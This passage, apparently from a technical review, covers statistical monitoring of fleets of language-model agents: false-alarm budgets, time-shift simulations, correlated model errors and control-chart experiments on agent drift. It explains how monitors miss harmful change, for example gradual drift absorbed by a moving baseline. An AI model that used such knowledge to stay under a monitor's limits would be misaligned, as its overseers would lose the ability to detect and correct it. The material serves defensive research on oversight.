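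An operator can also use e-detectors to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit.

### When false alarms cluster

The formula that converts a false-alarm rate per check into a probability over a longer period can mislead when false alarms cluster. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this effect in conversations where one AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret. Before each response, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) estimated whether the second agent was about to give in. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of model calls in harmless control conversations.

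Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If flags were independent, about 69 per cent of these episodes would have had at least one flag, but only 59 per cent did, which is roughly the rate expected from 17 independent calls. Raghav attributes the difference to clustering, since some episodes get several flags and others none. Variation in episode length may also explain part of it.

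If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload, whether or not the flags cluster. If a flag halts the agent, the operator needs a budget per episode, which is much harder to meet. The original threshold caught 82 per cent of the calls that revealed the secret. A stricter threshold, which halted about 5 per cent of the episodes without a leak, caught only 26 per cent of the episodes with a leak. Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes halted 29 per cent of the leak-free test episodes instead of about 5 per cent, so an operator should check any threshold on fresh in-control data.

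### What reviewers can handle

In practice, the budget depends on how many alarms people have time to investigate. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a company with an interest in the subject. Just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. The figure includes anomalies unrelated to AI agents. A false alarm may take less time because there is nothing to fix.

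At four hours each, the 1,180 false alarms from the hourly example would take about 4,700 hours a year, more than two people's full-time work. A team with ten hours a week for false alarms could handle about 130 a year. If the team allotted all 130 to Z, the limit on Z would fall from 3.69 to 2.17.

The team's gain depends on the size of the shift. If all 100 agents shift by 0.35, the average time to detection falls from about two and a half hours to just over one, which is hardly worth 129 extra false alarms a year. If they shift by only 0.1, it falls from more than 11 days to about eight hours. But a CUSUM on Z, tuned to that shift, would detect it in about 15 hours with only one false alarm a year, if successive hourly readings are independent. The team could then spend most of its time investigating alarms from individual agents or other fleet statistics.

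## Simulation: checking the budget on uncorrelated noise

A threshold taken from a formula implies a certain false alarm rate. To test it, an operator can run the monitor on simulated data in which nothing has drifted and the agents are unrelated. If the monitor raises more alarms than the formula predicts, the threshold, the baseline or the code is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence that the threshold will hold in practice, because the agents in a real fleet may be correlated even when nothing is wrong.

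### The protocol

The operator produces in-control data for the whole fleet in the same format as the real logs, then runs the monitor on it with frozen thresholds, from the raw measurements to the final alarm. This gives a count of alarms and a confidence interval for the false-alarm rate. An operator who adjusts a threshold after seeing the alarms has fitted it to that particular noise and needs fresh noise to test it again.

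A monitor that has lost its data feed also raises no false alarms, so the operator then has to add a known shift to the same data to confirm that the alarm can fire. The shift could be 2.5 extra escalations a day for each of 100 agents like the complaints agent, which is 0.5 standard deviations. In theory, the pooled statistic Z should detect this shift in about 97 per cent of checks. If the alarm fires in 97 of 100 injected checks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 91 to 99 per cent. The shift should be added to the raw logs, not the standardised scores, so that the test also covers the standardising step.

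### How many clean checks are enough

If each check has a false-alarm probability of a, the chance of no alarm in n independent checks is (1 − a)^n. For a = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5 per cent, so an operator who sees no alarm in 3,000 checks can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.001. Confirming a budget of one alarm in 8,760 checks with the same confidence takes about 26,000 checks without an alarm, or three years of hourly readings. In general, the number of checks needed is about three times the intended average run length.

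Requiring no alarms is a harsh test. A monitor that exactly meets its budget fails it 95 per cent of the time, and one with half the permitted rate fails 78 per cent of the time. A longer run can allow a few alarms. One alarm in 4,750 checks, or three in 7,760, also shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.001. If a computer generates the noise, the operator can run 100,000 checks. A count of 100 alarms then gives a confidence interval for the rate of about 0.0008 to 0.0012.

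If a CUSUM has a high threshold and restarts after each alarm, the same rule applies approximately to the total time without an alarm.

### Where the noise comes from

Independent draws from a normal distribution are the easiest noise to generate. They test the code and the arithmetic, but they can't show whether the agents' scores are normal. Suppose each of 100 agents refuses an average of one request a day, with counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. The per-agent limit of 4.26, which gives a fleet-wide false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent when scores are normal, then produces at least one false alarm in nearly 6 per cent of checks. The pooled statistic's false-alarm rate rises only to about 0.2 per cent, because the sum of the agents' counts is closer to normal than the individual counts are.

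The operator can simulate a fleet of unrelated agents by resampling residuals, which keeps the real shape of each agent's distribution. The operator fits the regular part of each agent's record, such as its weekly pattern, subtracts the fit to get the residuals, and draws from them separately for each agent. However, drawing single days at random destroys their autocorrelation. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that this kind of shuffling leads to the same inflated false-positive rates as formulas that assume independent readings.

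A simulation that ignores correlation between days can greatly understate the false alarm rate. Suppose the agents are unrelated, but each agent's score has a correlation of 0.5 with its score the day before. An operator who pools the scores over a week and uses the usual limit of 3.09 would get false alarms in about 2.4 per cent of checks. Simulations using independent normal draws or shuffled days would both give a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

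The operator can avoid this problem by shifting each agent's real log in time by its own random offset and wrapping the end round to the beginning. One agent's readings for a day in March might then line up with another's for a day in July. This removes the links between agents but keeps each agent's own distribution and almost all of its autocorrelation. *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018) uses this method on brain recordings and gives all the variables from one subject the same offset. Similarly, an agent's tool calls, refusals and working times should share one offset, to preserve the links between them.

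Physicists who search for gravitational waves have long used time shifts. A real wave reaches widely separated detectors at almost the same time, so when the physicists shift one detector's data by more than the travel time, any remaining coincidence is accidental. *Ameliorating transient noise bursts in gravitational-wave searches for intermediate-mass black holes* (2024) used enough shifts to produce the equivalent of 1,000 years of background data from three detectors.

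*Status of the joint LIGO–TAMA300 inspiral analysis* used 100 offsets of between 5 and 250 seconds in either direction, longer than the autocorrelation time of the noise but shorter than the time over which the detectors' behaviour changed. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) shows that small offsets leave the records partly aligned, and that a short record has too few clearly different offsets. If an agent's backlogs last about a week, a 90-day log has only about a dozen such offsets. Agents with a weekly rhythm also need offsets of whole weeks, or one agent's Sundays will line up with another's Mondays.

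Extra shifts only rearrange the same readings, so the error in the estimated false-alarm rate levels off as the number of shifts grows (Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues, 2009, *On the background estimation by time slides in a network*). Therefore, 26,000 clean checks made from a few months of logs are weaker evidence than 26,000 hours of new data, and a confidence interval that treats the checks as independent will be too narrow.

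Old incidents in a fleet's logs would make the threshold stricter than necessary, which is the safer error. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) explains that real signals left in the shifted data can coincide with noise by chance and raise the estimated false-alarm rate.

### A mismatched comparison in "Recursive Governance"

The check has to reproduce the calculation that the monitor performs in use. In *Recursive Governance*, the simulation of 17 agents mentioned earlier, the monitor averages the embeddings of 100 recent reasoning records for each of the highest-risk agents and measures the distance from a baseline average of 500. A common way to set the threshold is to split the baseline into two halves and measure how far apart they are by chance, which does not reproduce that calculation. With a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent,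 this method flagged about 90 per cent of normal high-risk agents.

The cause is a difference in sample size. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of records, so the noise in comparing two halves of 250 records each is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. For the comparison in use, between samples of 500 and 100 records, it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50 per cent more. The distance combines 128 dimensions, so it varies by only about 12 per cent from one in-control check to the next. A 50 per cent increase therefore puts nearly every normal agent over the limit.

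For the lowest-risk agents, whose baselines had only 50 records, the same method made the threshold too high, and one agent with injected drift received only the milder of two warnings. The paper's remedy is to draw two samples from the baseline records, in the sizes used in operation (500 and 100 for the high-risk agents), and measure the distance between their averages. With thresholds set this way, the monitor flagged none of the ten normal agents.

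That result supports the diagnosis but is weak evidence about the actual false-alarm rate. If the thresholds had exactly their intended rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, depending on risk level, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of no flags among these ten agents. Ten clean results can only rule out an average rate above about 26 per cent. The embeddings were also synthetic and independent, and according to the paper, autocorrelation in real records could make its thresholds too low.

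### What unrelated agents cannot show

Time shifts remove any correlation between agents, including correlation that is normal for the fleet. Suppose 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05 when nothing has drifted. The earlier formula then gives Z a standard deviation of 2.44 instead of 1, and an alarm with a limit of 3.09 fires in about 10 per cent of checks instead of 0.1 per cent. The same monitor would still pass the budget check on the shifted logs.

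Such a weak correlation matters because all the agents share the common factor from the earlier model. On a day when the factor is 1.4 standard deviations above its mean, each agent's expected score rises by only 0.31, but Z rises by 3.1, which is enough to trigger the alarm about half the time. Even a correlation of 0.0015 would double the false-alarm rate of a 100-agent fleet. The effect grows with the number of agents, and with 10,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the alarm would fire in about 45 per cent of checks.

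Dependence between streams could also make other fleet-level statistics unreliable. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that higher criticism tolerates mild dependence between p-values, but their own theory assumes independent streams.

Gravitational-wave researchers encountered this problem with two LIGO detectors at the same site, which shared some of their noise. According to *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009), time shifts worked well for pairs of detectors with independent noise, but underestimated the rate of false coincidences for this pair. Agents that share a model and a stream of requests resemble these two detectors.

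### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models chose among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

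Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, but using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave together instead of counting providers or model families.

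These percentages are not correlations, so they can't go directly into the formula for the variance of Z. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) do report correlations in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They recorded whether small open models correctly answered each of 50 questions from a test built around common misconceptions. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for runs of different models. The agents in these runs did not trade or communicate, so copying cannot explain the result.

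Begin and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent agents,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ten agents and ρ = 0.70, the value in their simulated markets, the formula gives 1.4. Its denominator is the variance of Z, so it also describes the loss of information in a fleet monitor. At ρ = 0.05, 100 agents are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that number above 20.

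The correlation also depends on training and configuration. Preference optimisation trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. A model update or new prompts could therefore change a fleet's normal correlation, and the operator would have to measure it again.

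*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for larger commercial models. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation arises because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters gave unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8.

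Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more broadly that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they added question difficulty to the analysis of the two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, whatever those models got wrong was counted as hard, so their errors looked unrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the Helm data whether the models are really independent or so similar that the method cannot detect their correlation.

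A false-alarm budget depends on whether the agents' scores rise and fall on the same days, whatever the cause. A batch of hard cases increases the variance of Z just as shared training does. These studies instead compare answers across questions. If a fleet answers the same test questions every day, the questions' difficulty is part of the baseline and does not make the scores move together. If all the agents receive the same new tasks each day, correlations of 0.4 or more are plausible. If each agent serves different customers, the correlation could be far lower. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation in the fleet's own logs.

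### False alarms in outbreak detection

Since the early 1990s, an automatic system in England and Wales has scanned laboratory reports of infectious disease every week for unusually high counts, using an algorithm that Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996. The system sets a separate limit for each organism, so its record shows how false-alarm budgets perform on real data when thresholds are individual, but not when the statistic is pooled.

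*Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* (Enki, Noufaily and colleagues, 2013) describes the data, which cover 3,303 types of organism with average counts ranging from about one in 1,000 weeks to more than 1,000 a week. For 59 per cent of the organisms analysed, the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. Some of the variation was shared across organisms, because total reports fell every Christmas and some laboratories sent their results in batches. Holidays and late logs could cause similar problems in a fleet of agents.

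The algorithm's limits are usually set to give a false-alarm probability of 0.5 per cent per organism per week. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that the actual rate was too high and identified two main causes. First, the algorithm used too few past weeks, at most seven from each of the previous five years. Second, to keep old outbreaks from distorting the baseline, it gave less weight to any past count more than about one standard deviation above the expected level, which in normally distributed data would include about 16 per cent of ordinary weeks. This made its estimates of the expected level and the variance too low.

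The revised algorithms use all the weeks in the five years, model the seasons explicitly, and reduce the weight of a past count only when it is much higher than expected. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) measures the improvement on real data with known outbreaks. To create these data, the paper separates each organism's record into a normal series and an outbreak series, moves the outbreaks forward by 12 months, and adds the two series together again. The shift preserves the seasons but breaks the link between each outbreak and the normal counts around it.

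The table shows the results for 959 organisms.

| Algorithm | False-positive rate | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revised, negative binomial limit | 0.76% | 51% |
| Revised, normal limit | 0.87% | 53% |

If all 959 organisms had data every week, the revisions would reduce the number of false flags from about 16 a week to seven or eight. They reduced detection mainly for shorter outbreaks. All three algorithms detected between 81 and 83 per cent of outbreaks lasting seven weeks or more, although the revised ones took about a week longer to detect the longest outbreaks.

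Even the revised rates are well above 0.5 per cent, and the true rates may be higher because of how Enki and colleagues separated the records. They treated almost any count more than two standard deviations above the fitted level as part of an outbreak, which removed many chance peaks from the normal series. For a fleet of agents, this suggests that a nominal rate can be wrong by a factor of three even after years of use, and that a better baseline can remove much of the error.

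A long baseline is not always possible. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how English health officials cut the revised algorithm's baseline to eight weeks during the COVID-19 epidemic because conditions were changing quickly. An operator might also have to shorten the baseline after a major model update and accept a less reliable false-alarm rate.

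### Allowing for normal correlation

The most direct remedy is to measure the variance of Z over a period with no known updates or incidents and raise the limit to match. Running the monitor on both the original and the shifted logs helps locate the source of error. Too many alarms on the shifted logs indicate a problem with individual agents' distributions or autocorrelation, while extra alarms on the original logs indicate correlation between agents.

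In the example with 100 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the limit rises from 3.09 to 7.54. If the operator estimates the variance from 200 independent quiet days, the true false-alarm rate will probably be between 0.0003 and 0.003, much lower than the 0.1 that the original limit gives. Correlations too weak to show up in 200 days can still matter. A correlation of 0.0015 doubles the false-alarm rate, and reliably detecting it would take about 1,800 readings. Picking days on which the fleet happened to move little would make the limit too low.

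The higher limit greatly reduces power. A common shift of 0.5, which Z detects in 97 per cent of checks when the agents are independent, now triggers the alarm in only 15 per cent. Even an unlimited number of agents would raise this to only about 20 per cent. If the common factor varies independently from day to day, pooling a week of scores raises the detection rate to 99 per cent. If the factor lasts for weeks, pooling helps much less.

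A second remedy is to subtract the common factor, most simply by subtracting the fleet average from every agent's score. This makes it easier to see a few agents drifting, but it also removes any shift that all the agents share. After the subtraction, the scores add up to zero every day, so Z can never raise an alarm. If 90 of the 100 agents rise by 0.5, the 90 misleadingly appear to have risen by only 0.05 and the ten unchanged agents to have fallen by 0.45. A more sophisticated estimate of the factor does not necessarily solve this. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model of shared causes can explain any pattern of agreement, which leaves no excess agreement to detect.

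Subtracting the effect of something measured outside the agents, such as the number of requests or the date of a holiday, is safer because it leaves a shared shift in place unless the shift follows the same pattern. But the operator has to know what drives the common factor and be able to measure it.

Operators can use control agents to account for causes they can't measure. The control agents should receive the same kinds of requests as the rest of the fleet but not the change that the operator is looking for. For example, they could run on an older version of the model. The monitor then tracks the difference between the fleet average and the control average. The table gives the percentage of checks that detect a shift of 0.5 in all 100 monitored agents, with a false-alarm probability of 0.001. It assumes that the common factor affects the control and monitored agents equally strongly.

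| Method | Normal correlation 0.05 | Normal correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher limit on Z | 15 | 1 |
| Subtract the fleet average | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the average of 20 control agents | 16 | 32 |
| Subtract the average of 100 control agents | 70 | 93 |

A small control group helps little when the correlation is weak, because the noise in its average is about as large as the common factor it removes. Subtracting only about half of the control average works better then, and raises the detection rate with 20 agents from 16 to 35 per cent. When the correlation is strong, using even 20 control agents works far better than raising the limit.

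Agents that share the fleet's normal fluctuations but not its drift are hard to find. Agents on another company's model would not be affected by a faulty update to the fleet's model, but they may respond differently to the same requests. In the tests by Begin and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 within the same model. Agents on an older version of the fleet's model are probably a closer match, but a changed tool or data source could affect them too, and the subtraction would then cancel the drift.

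## Experiments: detecting group change in language-model agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from formulas and simulated numbers, but two linked studies apply group-level methods to language-model agents. Bridgeford and Helm compare a fleet's answers on two dates and test whether the agents have changed as a group. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, follow a fleet continuously. The agents in this fleet learn from each other, so some change is legitimate, which makes it hard to choose a baseline.

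### A shared map of agents and dates

Bridgeford and Helm turn each agent's answers on each date into a table of numbers, then use the distances between tables to place the agents on a map. The method builds on work by Helm (2024), which introduced a way to map the "perspective" of each language model in a collection at a single point in time.

The new method maps all the dates together. With 99 agents and 14 dates, the map of the Congress fleet has 1,386 points and nearly a million distances between them. If D(i,j) is the distance between two tables, the aim is to find positions z that minimise

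the sum over all pairs of (distance from z(i) to z(j) − D(i,j))².

A separate map for each date could come out rotated or reflected, which would make an unchanged agent appear to move. On a joint map, an agent's positions on different dates are directly comparable.

### Testing one agent and testing a group

The agent-level test measures how far an agent's point moves between two dates. An unchanged agent's point also moves slightly, because its answers vary. To estimate how much movement chance can produce, the test pools the agent's answers to each question from both dates, repeatedly reassigns them to the two dates at random, and recalculates both positions on the original map each time. If few shuffles move the point as far as it actually moved, the test detects a change.

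The group-level test compares the whole cloud of points on one date with the cloud on another. It uses a version of the energy distance,

E = 2A − B − C.

Here, A is the average distance between one agent's point on the first date and a different agent's point on the second. B is the average distance between different agents on the first date, and C is the same average on the second date. Suppose one agent moves along a line from 0 to 2 and another moves from 1 to 3. Then A is 2 while B and C are both 1, so E is 2. If the second agent instead moves from 3 to 1, A is 1, B is 3 and C is 1, so E is −2.

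To set the threshold, the test recalculates E many times, each time swapping each agent's two dates with probability one half. Swapping the dates of only one agent in a pair reverses the sign of the pair's contribution to E, so E averages zero over the random swaps. A large positive E therefore means that many pairs of agents moved in the same direction. E can also respond to a change in the cloud's spread. But if half the fleet moves one way and half the other, the pairs' contributions partly cancel, as contributions do in the pooled statistic Z.

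The group test also takes much less computation because it reuses one set of distances for every swap, while the agent-level test recalculates distances and positions for every shuffle of every agent.

### Error rates and power in simulation

Bridgeford and Helm first tested both methods on simulated agents, half of which changed between two dates. The agent-level test has a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but it flagged between 5 and 10 per cent of the unchanged agents. Bridgeford and Helm attribute the excess to fitting the map to the same answers that the procedure then shuffles.

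They fix this with sample splitting, using a random half of each agent's answers to draw the map and the other half to run the test. The table shows the percentage of simulated agents that each version of the procedure flagged, in fleets of 25 agents answering ten questions.

| Answers per question | Unchanged agents, original test | Unchanged agents, split test | Changed agents, original test | Changed agents, split test |
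|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 90.5 | 78.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

Splitting the answers brings the false-positive rate close to 5 per cent but reduces power, because each half contains fewer answers. Collecting more answers without splitting them does not lower the rate enough. Even with 50 answers per question, the original test still flags about 7 per cent of unchanged agents.

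A small excess in each agent's false-positive rate can greatly increase the rate of false alarms for a fleet. Suppose an operator tests 99 independent agents and raises an alarm when at least 14 have p-values below 0.05. If each test's actual false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the alarm is false in about 0.04 per cent of checks. This rises to about 0.9 per cent if the actual rate is 7 per cent, and to about 12 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The split version is therefore better for any statistic that combines agent-level results.

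The group test kept its false-positive rate near 5 per cent throughout. For a small change, its power rose from about 50 per cent with ten agents per group to more than 95 per cent with 80. Bridgeford and Helm also tried a standard test that treats the agents at the two dates as unrelated samples, which had almost no power to detect the same change. The agents differ so much from each other that a small shared change is hard to detect unless the test compares each agent with its own past.

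The power of the agent-level test also rose, from 55 to 90 per cent, as the fleet grew from two agents to 100. This is because a larger fleet makes the map more stable, and so each agent's position less noisy, not because the test pools evidence of a shared shift.

The split test's power also depends on how many of the test questions a change affects. When a shift of fixed size affected the answers to all 20 questions, the test detected it in 79 per cent of cases. Detection fell to 39 per cent when the shift affected half of the questions, and when it affected only one, the test flagged changed agents about as often as unchanged ones. The other 19 questions add noise but no signal, just as unshifted agents do in Z. When the shift per question was increased to keep the total constant, power stayed between 70 and 80 per cent. A change confined to a narrow topic can therefore go undetected unless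 it is large or the operator has written questions about that topic.

### The Congress experiment

The Congress fleet ran on Ministral 8B throughout, so only the available tweets changed. For each question, an agent retrieved the two most relevant tweets. For a question about quarantine in April 2020, for example, the agent modelled on Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania retrieved a tweet about a parade that had helped to infect tens of thousands of people when it was held in his home town a century earlier.

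The agents answered 100 questions about public health, a control set about candy and chocolate, and a third set about general politics, which controls for ordinary changes in political opinion. In all, they gave about 10.4 million answers, which took roughly 126 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Testing one topic on one date took about three hours, so an operator with a single processor could not run this version every hour.

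The 14 dates are about six months apart and form 13 intervals. For each interval, Bridgeford and Helm ran the agent-level test on all 99 agents. On the public-health questions, the four intervals with the strongest evidence of change were the four in the first two years of the pandemic. If the intervals were ranked at random, the probability of this would be 1 in 715, assuming Bridgeford and Helm chose the two-year window before seeing the results.

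They also ranked the intervals by how far the agents moved on average, and compared this ranking with a ranking by closeness to April 2021, the middle of the window. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and averages zero when they are unrelated.

| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
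| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The contrast with confectionery is good evidence that the method detected more than a general change in style, but the contrast with politics is weaker evidence. With only 13 intervals, chance gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be noise. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bridgeford and Helm argue that the timing and the topic together support the conclusion that the agents' behaviour changed. But there is no independent record of which agents changed or by how much, so the experiment can't measure the method's power or its false-alarm rate on real agents.

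The result does not depend much on how the operator converts answers into numbers. The rankings of the intervals were almost identical across four embedding models, with correlations above 0.99. Changing the number of retrieved tweets between one and three had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.87, because the number of tweets can affect the answers themselves.

### How closely the group test agrees with the individual tests

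To check the group test, Bridgeford and Helm compared it with the agent-level results for the same intervals. They combined the agents' p-values using Fisher's method, then ranked the intervals by the combined results and by the group test. The two rankings agreed moderately well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69 for Republicans, 0.43 for Democrats and 0.62 for the whole fleet.

Bridgeford and Helm do not report any change that the group test detected but the individual tests missed. They aimed to show that the group test, which needs fewer resources, leads to similar conclusions, and they did not look for cases where it does better. Fisher's method also pools evidence from every agent, so their experiment compared two fleet-level statistics and does not show how the group test compares with per-agent thresholds.

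A fair comparison would give both approaches the same overall false-alarm rate. If a rate of 5 per cent is divided equally among 99 agents, each agent needs a p-value of about 0.0005 to raise an alarm. Most of the simulations used 1,000 shuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.001, so no agent could raise an alarm however much it had changed. The test would need at least 1,979 shuffles. The operator could then introduce a slight change in every agent and count how often each approach detects it. Until someone runs such an experiment on language-model agents, the advantage of pooling rests on theory and on simulations with artificial data.

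### From two dates to a continuous chart

Testing a fleet at two dates shows whether it has changed, but agents that learn will change even when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues wanted a monitor that allows for this. They start from the same kind of map and measure how much the cloud of agents differs between every pair of times. A second round of mapping turns these differences into a path, with one point for the whole fleet at each time. When the path has one dimension, each point is a single number that the operator can plot on a control chart.

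The chart raises an alarm when the latest reading is more than k standard deviations from the mean of a reference window. Helm and colleagues compare a fixed window, which covers an initial period, with a moving window, which covers the most recent readings.

They tested both on a simulated system of five agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent began with its own set of questions and answers in memory and learned the rest by questioning the others. Eight of the ten questions had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other two changed on average once every 250 rounds. Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on the changing questions, roughly chance level. Agents that gave more weight to recent memories did much better, so good performance in this system required some lasting change in behaviour.

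With a fixed window covering rounds 100 to 300, the readings gradually fell below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms. Helm and colleagues call these false alarms. The fleet had changed, so the alarms were correct for a monitor designed to detect any drift, but they were no use for finding faults. With a moving window of 200 rounds, the readings stayed mostly within the limits.

### Why a moving baseline absorbs slow change

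A moving baseline measures the fleet's recent change, while a fixed baseline measures its total change. The table shows the expected standardised score under each baseline when the mean rises suddenly by 0.8 standard deviations and when it rises steadily by 0.01 a day. The moving baseline uses a 50-day window.

| Change | Time since it began | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise of 0.8 | First day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
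| | 25 days | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| | 50 days | 0.8 | 0 |
| Steady rise of 0.01 a day | 50 days | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| | 200 days | 2.0 | 0.26 |

After 200 days of steady change, the complaints agent would escalate 30 cases a day instead of 20. The moving baseline would have risen almost as much, so each day's score would look nearly normal. The average of the last w readings lags by about w/2 readings, so the score reflects only about half a window of change. A longer window makes slow drift easier to see, but it also makes the monitor react more to legitimate learning.

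Shortening the window also raises the false-alarm rate, because the monitor has fewer readings from which to estimate the mean and standard deviation. Helm and colleagues give a formula for this rate when readings are independent and normally distributed. With limits at three standard deviations, the rate is 0.31 per cent for a window of 200 readings and nearly 0.9 per cent for a window of 20, compared with 0.27 per cent when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly.

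Helm and colleagues suggest adding a statistic that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM. Whether this helps depends on the baseline. In the steady-rise example, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.8 adds 0.8z − 0.32 each day. With the fixed baseline, these additions become positive on average after 40 days, and the CUSUM then climbs to an alarm. With the moving baseline, z averages only 0.26, so the additions average about −0.12 and the CUSUM keeps falling back towards zero. Tuning it to a smaller shift would catch this drift but still miss a slower one, because a CUSUM can't recover evidence that the baseline has already removed.

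The five-agent system showed the same pattern when Helm and colleagues made one agent give wrong answers. An abrupt change produced several alarms in a row. When the change was gradual, the limits moved with the readings and the chart produced few alarms, although the other agents picked up the wrong answers and became less accurate.

An operator can run both charts. The moving baseline can detect sudden faults, while the fixed one shows how far the fleet has moved since the last review. The fixed chart will also raise alarms for legitimate learning, so people need to review its alarms, and the operator should reset the fixed baseline only after a review.

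### Larger runs without a language model

Running hundreds of simulations with a real language model was too expensive, so Helm and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule. The rule looks up the question in an agent's memory and returns the stored answer, or "I don't know" if there is none. If the stored answer is the planted wrong one, the rule repeats it with a probability of about 80 per cent, matching the real model's rate. They found that accuracy over time was nearly identical with the rule and with the real model. However, the rule never rephrases an answer or makes a mistake of its own, so these runs test how information spreads and not how language models behave.

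The system ran 100 times with no planted change, 100 times with a fast one and 100 times with a slow one. The slow change raised fewer alarms than the fast one at every limit tested. With limits at five standard deviations, its alarm rate was almost the same as with no change.

Further runs used networks of 100 to 100,000 agents. In the larger networks, the monitor questioned a fixed panel of 100 agents, which always included one of the agents with the planted change. Helm and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times with a gradual change and 30 times without. In one configuration, the change began in 100 of 100,000 agents and the wrong answer spread to 57 per cent of the others, yet the chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in the matching runs without a change.

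Many of these comparisons rest on very few alarms. In several configurations, runs without a change produced at most one alarm in 4,800 checks, and runs with a change produced one to four. Independent normal readings would produce at least 13 false alarms in that many checks. The chart was therefore much less sensitive than its nominal limits imply. A chart calibrated to its intended false-alarm rate might have detected more.

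The monitor also had some sensitivity to the change. With a smaller set of questions, the wrong answer reached all the other agents, and in networks of 1,000 or more agents the alarm rate was 1.4 to 1.8 times that of matching runs without the change. These increases were statistically significant, but an operator would have no matching run for comparison and would find it hard to recognise such a small increase in a low alarm rate.

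### What Helm and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline can detect a sudden lasting shift only for a limited time. Once the whole window lies after the shift, the probability of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate, because adding the same amount to every reading does not change how far the latest one is from the average of the rest. They also prove that a sufficiently slow change can move the fleet a given distance while the probability of an alarm at each check stays close to the false-alarm rate. A revised proof applies only up to a maximum distance and only if enough agents change.

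They show that a legitimate change larger than the limit leads to alarms when the baseline is fixed. Their claim that the probability of an alarm then approaches one is too strong for a single check. If the mean moves just past a limit of three standard deviations, only about half of the readings fall outside it. Repeated checks would still raise an alarm quickly.

These proofs cover charts with a fixed or a moving window. Helm and colleagues make the much broader conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. They have proved neither this nor the converse, that for any particular slow change, some monitor can detect it.

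Their own simulations also violate several of the assumptions behind the proofs:

- The proofs assume that in-control readings are independent. In the simulations, agents carry their memories from one round to the next, and the position of each point on the path depends on its distances to all the others.
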